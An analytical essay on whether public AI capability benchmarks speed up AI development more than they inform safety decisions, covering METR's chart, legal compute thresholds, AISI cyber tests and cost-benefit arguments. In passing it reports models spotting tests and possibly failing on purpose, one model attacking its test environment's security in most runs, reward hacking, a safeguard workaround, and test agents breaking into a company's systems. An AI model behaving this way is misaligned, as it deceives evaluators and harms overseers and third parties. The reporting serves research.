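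There is some evidence on the other side. The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to outdo each other's scores. In October 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the company's research plans partly in terms of task length. He said that models could handle tasks of about five hours and that he expected this to grow rapidly. That is fairly close to the roadmap Kwa said was missing, although OpenAI's actual goals were to build an AI research intern and then a full AI researcher by set dates, with no target for task length in hours.

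Developers had strong commercial reasons to work on long software tasks even without METR's chart. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had explicitly targeted and where a computer can check the answers. Its evidence includes measures other than METR's, so the chart isn't needed to explain why progress in those areas sped up. By serving as a target, the chart has probably made AI capable of long software tasks no more than a few weeks sooner.

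### How much spending could a chart explain?

Revenue growth and competition explain most of the investment better than scaling curves and capability charts do. When Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it had raised $13 billion, it emphasized that its annualized revenue had grown from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in eight months. Large technology companies also invest because they fear losing customers to each other. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much.

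The biggest spenders also know far more than any chart shows. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks that some measurements would help its rivals. It has not objected on those grounds to METR publishing the time horizons of its released models, which suggests that it considers them much less useful to a competitor.

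Shareholders and lenders don't have that private information, and companies need their support to keep spending. If public charts, including METR's, persuaded them to provide 5% more money for AI computing, companies could have up to 5% more compute. With training compute growing fivefold a year, they would then reach a given amount of compute about 11 days sooner (ln 1.05/ln 5 = 0.03 years). Even 10% more would save only about three weeks. The actual gain would be smaller, because chips and memory are scarce and part of the extra money would go to higher prices.

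The effect would be larger if the charts raised the growth rate of spending. Another 5% every year for three years would increase the lead to about a month. A share of 1% to 5% seems reasonable for all such charts together, given how much of the investment came before METR's chart and how much of it revenue and rivalry can explain. If investors have been overestimating what the curve means for real work, some of that gain could reverse when they find out.

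## What do safety work and governments gain from the same measurements?

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often to detect dangerous abilities. Its tasks can resemble those in an ordinary benchmark. To break into a simulated company network, for example, a model has to read code, run programs and fix its own mistakes, much as it does when it repairs software. A developer could also train a model on such tasks. If these tests speed up AI, they are worth building only when the results lead someone to make a better decision.

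In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) recommend that developers test small experimental models before a large training run, then test the large model at regular intervals during the run and again before release. A worrying result should delay or stop the run, so they advise developers not to promise investors a firm release date. They also recommend separate tests of whether a model is inclined to use a dangerous ability, since a model that has the ability may still be well behaved.

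### Promises that depend on a test

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, describes if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a certain precaution, such as pausing training until its security is better, if a model has a certain dangerous ability. People who expect little from AI can accept such a promise as easily as people who expect a lot, because it places little burden on the developer unless the ability appears.

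In a call for proposals for early 2025, Open Philanthropy warned that evaluations were not mature enough for this role. One problem was that they could show that a model lacked a dangerous ability, but not that it had one. A model that fails easy hacking exercises can't attack a bank, so failure reassures the developer. A pass tells the developer little, because a bank is much harder to attack than an exercise. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would seriously help someone make biological weapons, but had not shown that it would. It applied its stricter precautions anyway and released the model.

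The number of attempts also affects whether a test detects an ability. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a small, weakly defended network. AISI reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true chance of success was 30% per attempt, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have missed the ability about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). An attacker who could try ten times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

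Testers can get an earlier warning by counting partial progress. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the simulated attack's 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. If AISI had recorded only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that could not complete the first step.

Governments can use the same tests for forecasting. AISI compares the best models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In 2025 the open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind, and AISI has since measured narrower gaps. Defenders can use the gap to guess how long they have before criminals can freely run a model as capable as today's best. But AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

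### Why laws count arithmetic

Lawmakers want a threshold that a developer can check before training begins. Training compute works because a developer can estimate it from the model's planned size and the amount of training text.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to start fining developers in August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains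 how they test for catastrophic risks.

At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 billion parameters, and 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for about 910 billion. Both legal thresholds are based on the finding that a model's error falls smoothly as training compute grows. They don't depend on DeepMind's 2022 rule for splitting compute between model size and text, so the part of scaling research that saved developers the most compute was of little use to lawmakers.

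Training compute is a rough proxy for danger. Scaling laws predict a model's error rather than its danger, and nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Better algorithms make the proxy even less reliable. Ho and colleagues estimated from earlier models that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. If that has continued, it has fallen about 23-fold since EU negotiators agreed on their 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in December 2023. A model as good as a 10²⁵-FLOP model of that time would now need about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 40% more than GPT-3 used. Ho and colleagues' range of plausible halving times implies a fall of between 6-fold and 150-fold.

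The EU's count also leaves out the computing customers use when they run a model for longer to get better answers. It covers only computing that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. On some problems in the 2024 research from Berkeley and Google DeepMind, extra computing at the time of use made up for a 14-fold difference in model size. If two such models were trained on the same text, one trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the EU's threshold, might with extra computing beat one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above it, on those problems.

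Nobody knows how far thinking time can replace training. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that experiments tend to show logarithmic gains at best, as OpenAI's plots for o1 did, so large improvements are expensive. But an ability too expensive to use at release may become affordable as computing gets cheaper, even if the model doesn't change. For its simulated attack, AISI therefore plotted how many steps each model completed against how many tokens it used, up to 100 million.

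The EU and California both allow for the weakness of a fixed compute threshold. The Commission can change its threshold, and it can apply the same duties to a model below it based on other evidence, including benchmark results. California's Department of Technology must regularly recommend whether to update the state's definition. Training compute is still a reasonable first filter because it picks out a small number of developers for closer attention, but regulators need tests to find out what those developers' models can do.

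### The test that delayed GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a capability test changing a company's plans. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model gets a "Critical" rating for cyber ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when told only the goal.

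On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for one of its models. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had enough evidence to give the model the rating, and had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards.

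A public benchmark played only a small part. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a private version from 20 more recent flaws. It also asked experts to assess the model against well-protected software. Both gave much better evidence than the public score. OpenAI could have obtained both without ExploitBench, though the benchmark's design saved it some work.

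OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but this was because of an accident. Agents taking another cyber test, ExploitGym, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-6 Astra was not involved. The accident may have made OpenAI more cautious about the August results, and shows that testing dangerous abilities can itself cause harm.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, offers some outside evidence by comparing the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the firm's own challenges. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. This is good evidence of a large improvement but weaker evidence for a Critical rating. Irregular's difficulty labels also seem rough, since GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges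 than on Medium ones.

### What AISI's December tests added

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical.

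OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical three months before the results, so they did not cause that rating. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, days before OpenAI launched the model with the same rating. AISI could have told OpenAI its findings privately, but OpenAI already had strong reasons to expect that an improved version of a Critical model would be Critical too.

The tests were more useful to people outside OpenAI, who would otherwise have had to rely mostly on the company's own rating. AISI has less reason than a company to exaggerate a model's abilities for publicity or understate them to avoid restrictions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a warning that progress in AI changes the risks for every organization. AISI's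 tests therefore probably changed the government's advice, even if they had no effect at OpenAI.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a real company with good security. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test may also have little use left. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to last much longer. AISI can still compare models by time and cost. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But AISI will need a harder network to find out what the next models can do that these can't.

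### Washington's interventions

The US government has intervened more forcefully than the UK, but it is harder to tell what part tests played. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for anyone who was not a US national. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes.

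The administration's explanation involves a test of safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies tested Fable 5 and found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. The new information was that people could access these abilities. No benchmark score was needed to show that they existed, because Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model.

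Politics probably affected the government's response. A comment in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the order to a feud that began when Anthropic insisted on limiting military use of its models. The commenter suspects that officials weren't seriously alarmed by the model. That is only a suspicion, and the workaround was a real problem, but barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using its models seems an unusually harsh way to get a safeguard repaired.

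A government test helped end the ban on June 30. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a program that detects and blocks harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's center for testing AI, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". According to CyberScoop, the classifier blocks the reported techniques 99.9% of the time. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so Anthropic also has to notice and stop people who keep trying. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce, which suggests that negotiation also mattered.

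There is even less evidence that a test determined what happened to GPT-5.6. Stratfor reports that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its new models only to organizations vetted by the government. Officials may have seen worrying test results in private, but they published none. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, and the model later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Ten weeks after the restriction, OpenAI broadly released GPT-6 Astra, which was much more capable but also had stronger safeguards. If the government had been acting on measured ability alone, we would expect it to have restricted GPT-6 Astra more tightly than GPT-5.6.

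Tests may come to have a more formal role. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump's June 2026 order rules out mandatory licensing but provides for a government benchmark to determine whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. However, the administration reportedly finalized its framework for testing models in August without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. While the framework stays secret, developers don't know which results would lead officials to hold back a model, and the public can't tell whether officials acted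 on a test result or a political dispute.

### Thresholds crossed and models released

Sceptics can point out that GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical threshold and OpenAI released it anyway, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI had written the threshold, run most of the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests for harmful cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other safeguards would have to stop the remaining 8.5%.

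This is a fair criticism of letting companies judge themselves, but it doesn't show that the test was useless. OpenAI had promised stronger safeguards at the Critical level, but had never promised to withhold such a model permanently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company significantly strengthened its protections before the release. Without the test, OpenAI would probably have released the model sooner and with weaker protections. Still, many people expect much more than a few weeks' delay and better safeguards when they hear that a model has crossed a company's highest danger threshold.

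Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, and people about 92%. Models have become much more capable since. A low score on a hacking test is therefore less reassuring, since the model might have failed on purpose, but a high score is still as believable, because a model can't break into a simulated network just by noticing that it is simulated.

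A model's ability to recognize a test matters more when testers want to know how it behaves. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These results can't show whether the newer model is better behaved, as OpenAI believes, or has become better at spotting traps.

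A model might also improve through practice after release, and then a test before release can't set an upper limit on its ability. Epoch AI tests for such improvement by having models play a long strategy board game repeatedly. So far the models have improved little, if at all.

A sound test is useful only if someone acts on it, and policymakers may respond more to products and accidents. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no specific duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added detailed rules for the models behind chatbots in 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, though benchmark scores had been rising for years. Epoch AI suggests that cyber benchmark results were arguably already alarming before the Hugging Face accident. But once policymakers decide to act, they still need a way to choose which models their rules should cover, so benchmarks may affect the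 content of a law more than its timing.

### Which benefits need a public benchmark?

Without any public tests, people outside the industry would depend on developers to tell them what AI can do. Secret government testing solves only part of this problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the US government test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, but officials can keep the results to themselves. Voters, researchers and companies defending their networks also need to know what AI will soon be able to do. Public results let outsiders compare developers and notice if progress speeds up.

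Public benchmarks also helped governments start testing models without having to invent every test themselves. The UK and US institutes were both new when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024. They used Cybench (hacking exercises), LAB-Bench (biology research) and tasks from METR. Open Philanthropy had paid for benchmarks used in this work. The UK institute, AISI, has since studied more than 30 leading systems and now builds its own tests, so another public set of hacking exercises would help it much less.

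| Use | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Detecting a dangerous ability before release | A private evaluation by the developer or a regulator |
| Triggering promised precautions | A private evaluation that a regulator or another independent party can check |
| Applying a legal threshold | A compute figure reported to the regulator, and a private evaluation in doubtful cases |
| Forecasting | Results from many models over time; they must be public if outsiders are to make forecasts |
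| Informing people outside the industry | Published results from a source they can trust |

None of these uses strictly requires the test questions to be public. AISI informed the public about Zero Energy by publishing its results and a general description of the network. A private evaluation shared with a regulator also gives developers less to copy.

Not building such tests would do little to prevent the abilities they measure, at least for hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees cyber ability increasingly emerging as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. Developers have strong commercial reasons to improve both, so a hacking test probably hastens the danger much less than it would if developers had to train for hacking specifically.

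The best argument for publishing the questions is that it lets more people find mistakes in them. A review found fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's mostly private problems, 18 months after the benchmark's announcement. In a mathematics test, such errors mostly distort the scores. If a regulator's secret test had as many errors, the regulator might hold back a safe model or approve a dangerous one, and outside researchers would have little chance of noticing.

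## How do people who count both costs and benefits reach different answers?

Most people who argue about capability tests accept that the tests inform the public and also help developers at least a little, but they disagree about the size of each effect. Paul Christiano made the most careful comparison in a 2023 essay, when he headed the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit whose testing team became METR. He estimated that the benefits of sharing information about AI's capabilities were 5 to 10 times the costs. He called this a wild guess, but he explained enough of his reasoning that others can change the numbers and see how the estimate changes.

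### Christiano's calculation

Suppose a published test brings AI progress forward by one day. Everyone then has one day less to prepare. But early effort also uses up easy improvements, so a fraction r of the day comes back later. If a later day is worth v times as much as a day now, the net cost, measured in present days, is

cost = 1 − r·v

For language-model agents, Christiano estimated r at about 0.5, with a range of 0 to 0.9. He thought an extra day once AI is very powerful would probably be worth two days now, because many more people would be working on safety by then and they could study systems much like the dangerous ones.

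| Share of the day that comes back (r) | Value of a later day (v) | Net cost of a one-day speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | −0.8 days (a gain) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 days |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 days |
| 0 | Any | 1 day |

So two people can agree with every step of the argument and still disagree about whether a speed-up does any harm.

The share that comes back, r, can also be negative, which means that an early push speeds up later progress too. Christiano points out that r must average zero over all kinds of progress, because bringing everything forward by one day brings powerful AI forward by exactly one day. He expected r to be positive in areas with little investment and negative in areas with a lot. He put it above zero for software and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing. When a chart attracts investors, the effect therefore depends on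 what their money buys. If it buys existing chips, the next increase has to wait until someone makes more, but if it builds a chip factory, the speed-up may grow. With r = −0.3 and v = 2, a one-day speed-up loses 1.6 days.

On the benefit side, Christiano argued that developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on precautions. For example, how well a company should guard a model depends on what a thief could do with it. Even a cautious company can fail if it wrongly believes its model can't tell a test from real use. He also expected governments to respond mainly to what AI can do, unless a serious accident came first. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

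Christiano worried even less about speeding up agents. If companies spent billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on turning them into agents, a small investment later could suddenly make AI much more capable. Earlier work on agents would make the change more gradual. He also expected agents to be fairly safe, because they would work through steps that people could read and check.

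Christiano's ratio of 5 to 10 already allows for time that comes back, though he doesn't give the values of r and v behind it. Suppose they implied a net cost of 0.2 days for each day of speed-up (r = 0.4 and v = 2). Someone who thinks no time comes back would put the cost five times higher, which lowers the ratio to between 1 and 2, and should still slightly favor sharing. To oppose sharing, they would also have to think the benefits are smaller than Christiano believed, as most of his critics do.

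### Cotra's survey

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, was preparing to fund new measurements of what language models can do in the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought the benefits outweighed the harm. She worried about the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each take a risky action, the most optimistic may go ahead even though most of the others think it harmful. So she asked 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI whether the funding would do more good than harm.

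Of the 47 people asked, 30 replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative, and four didn't know. Their first instincts were less favorable, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, supporters would have outnumbered opponents by 25 to 18.

Low turnout is therefore a minor problem, but the survey had others. One commenter argued that an independent party should have run it. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the recipients herself, began her message with "I want to launch", and did not make the replies anonymous, so people who hoped for a grant had a reason to be polite. Cotra also disclosed that she was married to Christiano, which made his organization's testing team ineligible for the money.

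Some of the reservations are more useful than the totals. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had no idea whether the funding would help. He thought tests might give people a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do when a test found something dangerous. He would have preferred immediate hard limits on capabilities. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, leaned positive but said it depended on what the money bought. He thought a $5 million training run on a wide range of game environments would be bad, but experiments costing less than $1 million were probably fine. One supporter thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time.

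### The case against

In a 2026 essay, a former contributor to METR's test suite reached nearly the opposite conclusion about METR's time-horizon chart. The author asked whose decisions the chart had informed. It had helped safety researchers plan their work. But in January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's doubling time and called the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". The author thought the chart had probably brought AI companies more money, because venture capitalists tend to follow one another.

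The author compares AI risk to a tragedy of the commons, in which a few people profit from something that harms everyone. AI companies and their investors gain from automation, while the public bears the risk of catastrophe and lost jobs. Information that is more useful to the companies than to the public worsens this problem. The author, who worked on general capability tests, writes, "I am now less proud of having done that work."

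The Sequoia article is better evidence of investors using the chart than anything in the press coverage, because it cites the chart as a reason to bet on AI. It doesn't show how much money followed, and the investment boom was already under way before METR published the chart. The author also acknowledges that governments seem to learn from such evidence, and isn't sure the overall effect is bad.

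The essay praises some tests, such as METR's tests of how easily people can monitor a model, because they give developers the goal of making models easier to monitor, whereas a general capability score gives them only the goal of raising the score.

Participants were blunter in a February 2026 discussion that Charlie_Guthmann (2026) started with *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (EV is expected value, the average outcome weighted by probability.) Nick Laing answered "probably negative EV", because benchmarks give companies a contest to win and a better way to measure progress, and give investors a reason to invest. He thought that only an obvious change in what AI could do, or an accident that affected the public, would make anyone sound the alarm. Michael Dickens agreed that nobody with power would act on a benchmark. When safety researchers raise concerns, he wrote, "the people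 with the actual power continue to ignore them". His examples included companies that had released models even though the models might have crossed the companies' own thresholds for helping to make dangerous weapons.

Charlie Steiner asked on GreaterWrong why anyone counts capability benchmarks as safety work. He saw the point of testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, because companies can use the results to make their products safer, but he objected to benchmarks for programming and AI research. One reply was that developers don't need more benchmarks to find their models' weaknesses, so another would hardly speed them up. Another was that many people in the technology industry still dismissed AI and needed proof, though the person who made this argument noted that a benchmark that convinces doubters may also convince people "who might then fund you and respect you".

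### What competitors do with the news

Companies can also use test results to see how they compare with their rivals. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a developer might sacrifice safety to catch up if the results showed it was behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this concern, based on a short, simplified race. But its main findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not registered in advance, and players who made unsafe choices put only themselves at risk.

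Economists' and political scientists' mathematical models of such races differ on whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's abilities. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013), each team can move faster by skimping on safety, and more information about the other teams increases the danger. But that model assumes the team with the best performance always wins.

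Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. Each of two states starts with a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its performance is k = x − s, so safety slows it down. State 1 wins with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is how decisive the race is. If m is 0, the winner is random, and if m is very large, the state with even slightly better performance almost always wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s.

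Suppose two equally capable states are both perfectly safe, and losing is as bad for each of them as a disaster. Each has a 50% chance of a good outcome. If m = 1 and one state lowers its safety to 0.8, it wins 55% of the time but has a good outcome only 44% of the time (0.8 × 0.55), so cutting safety isn't worth it. If m = 20, the same cut lets it win 98% of the time and have a good outcome 79% of the time, so it has a strong incentive to cut safety.

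In this model, public knowledge of capabilities leads states to compete less if they are far apart, but states that learn they are close may cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In a summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that revealing capabilities seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

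So far, the leading companies have stayed close together, which suggests that a small lead isn't very decisive yet. That could change if AI that does AI research lets a company turn a small lead into a large one. The same published scores might then be harmless at one stage of the race and dangerous at another.

In two newer models, secrecy makes restraint harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1. The firms could agree to go no faster than safety research, with each threatening to race if the other breaks the agreement. But if a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. With a six-month delay and g = 0.5, that lead equals three months of work at full speed.

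At intermediate levels of risk, the agreement holds only if the delay is short enough. If a disaster is unlikely enough, the firms race regardless of the delay, and if it is likely enough, they hold back even with long delays. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, finds that when firms have only very unreliable information about each other, neither may ever stop. These results support frequent checks on companies' unreleased models, for instance by outside evaluators, much more than they support another public benchmark of models that anyone can already use.

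Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a company that has found a dangerous ability in its own model. A public warning helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the company has made progress. In one example, better defenses lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4 points. In that case, a warning reduces the risk on average if the rival speeds up less than 75% of the time.

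If a company's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of accidents, it will give one only when it expects the defenses to outweigh the rival's response. In Ding's model, such warnings always make accidents less likely overall, but they may not if the company also gets publicity or a subsidy for speaking up. This exception matters for benchmarks because their publishers usually get funding and attention.

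Companies react to news of a rival's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumors that someone else had made a breakthrough. Nobody knows how much later OpenAI would have started without the rumors.

### How the 2023 assumptions have held up

Christiano's expectation about agents has proved the least accurate. In a discussion below his essay, Habryka predicted that developers would train agents end to end, rewarding a model for completing a complicated task and letting it work out how. Christiano thought such training would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy", but it went on to drive much of models' progress in mathematics and programming. He also thought agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, but the startups that build training environments now treat it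 as one of their main problems.

He was right about some other things. He offered to bet that the gap between answering at once and reasoning step by step would keep growing, and o1 widened it greatly. He also expected models trained this way to keep breaking tasks into steps that look understandable and to use the same tools people use.

Christiano's hope that faster progress on agents would itself improve safety has lost much of its support, but the case for sharing information about capabilities doesn't depend on that hope. Habryka disagreed with him about agents and still thought sharing the information was good overall.

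Christiano also thought that progress did not depend much on detailed knowledge of models' weaknesses. That was reasonable in 2023, but companies now buy or build practice tasks for particular skills, so knowing exactly where a model fails has become much more valuable. A public benchmark can show this, but companies can learn it more precisely from their own tests and customers. Knowledge of weaknesses therefore probably matters more than Christiano thought, though the public part of that knowledge still matters fairly little to the largest developers.

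The formula gives a less favorable result now than it did in 2023. Agents are no longer a neglected area where early effort uses up easy improvements, so by Christiano's reasoning r should have fallen, perhaps to around zero. The later days that he considered twice as valuable may also have arrived, since models can already do research and break into well-protected networks. If so, a day lost now would be worth about as much as a day returned next year, and v would be closer to 1. A net loss of 0.8 days or more for each day of speed-up seems more reasonable today than a net loss of zero.

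The benefits have probably shrunk too, at least for general measures of capability. Christiano expected sharing to help most in the few years after 2023, while AI could still surprise people, and thought dangerous abilities would become increasingly clear after that. Most policymakers probably now know that AI can write software without seeing a chart. But tests of specific dangers have become more useful, because companies and governments now have rules that depend on them.

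### What the disagreement comes down to

A commenter on Christiano's essay thought the main question was what people would have done anyway. A tester who turns a new model into an agent in a controlled setting adds little danger if thousands of users are about to do the same, but might add more by building a better agent than anyone else would have tried to build. Christiano thought other people would easily have come up with most such ideas. Several people independently discovered within two months of GPT-3's release that it could reason step by step, and OpenAI had discussed the idea before training the model. But developers went 26 months without correcting the 2020 rule for model size, even though checking it was inexpensive, so companies don't always find a valuable idea quickly, even with good reason to look for it.

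Christiano and the former METR contributor both think outsiders learn more from a public chart than developers do, but Christiano was thinking mainly of policymakers and people deciding on precautions, while the contributor was thinking of investors. Both groups read the same charts, so the answer depends on which group changes its behavior more. Christiano expected investors' extra enthusiasm to have diminishing returns because companies were already short of computing power and trained scientists. The shortage of chips and memory in 2026 supports him, since it makes the initial speed-up smaller, even if slower progress later now offsets less of it.

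The largest disagreement is about whether anyone will act on a warning. Anthropic's recent delay gives a sense of how much a pause might achieve. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announcing that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model predicts the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

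The two views are compatible. A six-week delay matters a lot to a company competing with its rivals, but Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The forecast covers only the training delay, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If a six-week delay in a leading company's main training run delays dangerous AI by only a few days, a benchmark that helps developers with one skill for a month may bring it forward by even less. Better programming could matter more, though, because it speeds up other research.

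Suppose a benchmark brings dangerous capabilities forward by three days, and none of that time is recovered later. It would break even in expected time if it raised the chance of a one-year government delay to AI development by 0.8 percentage points (3/365). Now suppose it can only persuade a leading company to wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that waiting this long throughout the period of rapid automation would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. To break even, the benchmark would have to raise the chance that the company does this by about 21 percentage points (3/14), which would be a large effect for a test score.

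Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that a few days matter little compared with that. Someone who thinks a long slowdown is possible, and that evidence makes it more likely, can therefore accept a small acceleration. But if Dickens is right that people with power ignore such evidence, even a three-day acceleration does harm and brings no benefit. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to delay GPT-6 Astra for several weeks counts against the strongest version of his view, but the company relied mostly on private tests and still released the model.

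## Can measurements inform without helping developers as much?

People who disagree about whether capability tests do more good than harm could still agree to make them less useful to developers. The public mostly needs to know how well a model did and whether to believe the result. Developers gain more from the questions, the answers and quick, repeated scoring, and a test's makers can withhold some of these.

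| Choice | What it denies developers | What it costs others |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tasks private | Training material | Outsiders can't find faulty tasks |
| Publish questions but hold out the answers | Ready-made rewards for training | Someone has to run a scoring service |
| Publish results without task details | Ideas for new practice tasks | Readers can't judge what the score means |
| Delay publication | Fast feedback and publicity | Warnings come late |
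| Publish no leaderboard | A contest to win | Comparing models takes more work |
| Use a small test with no training set | Most of the training material | Scores are less precise |
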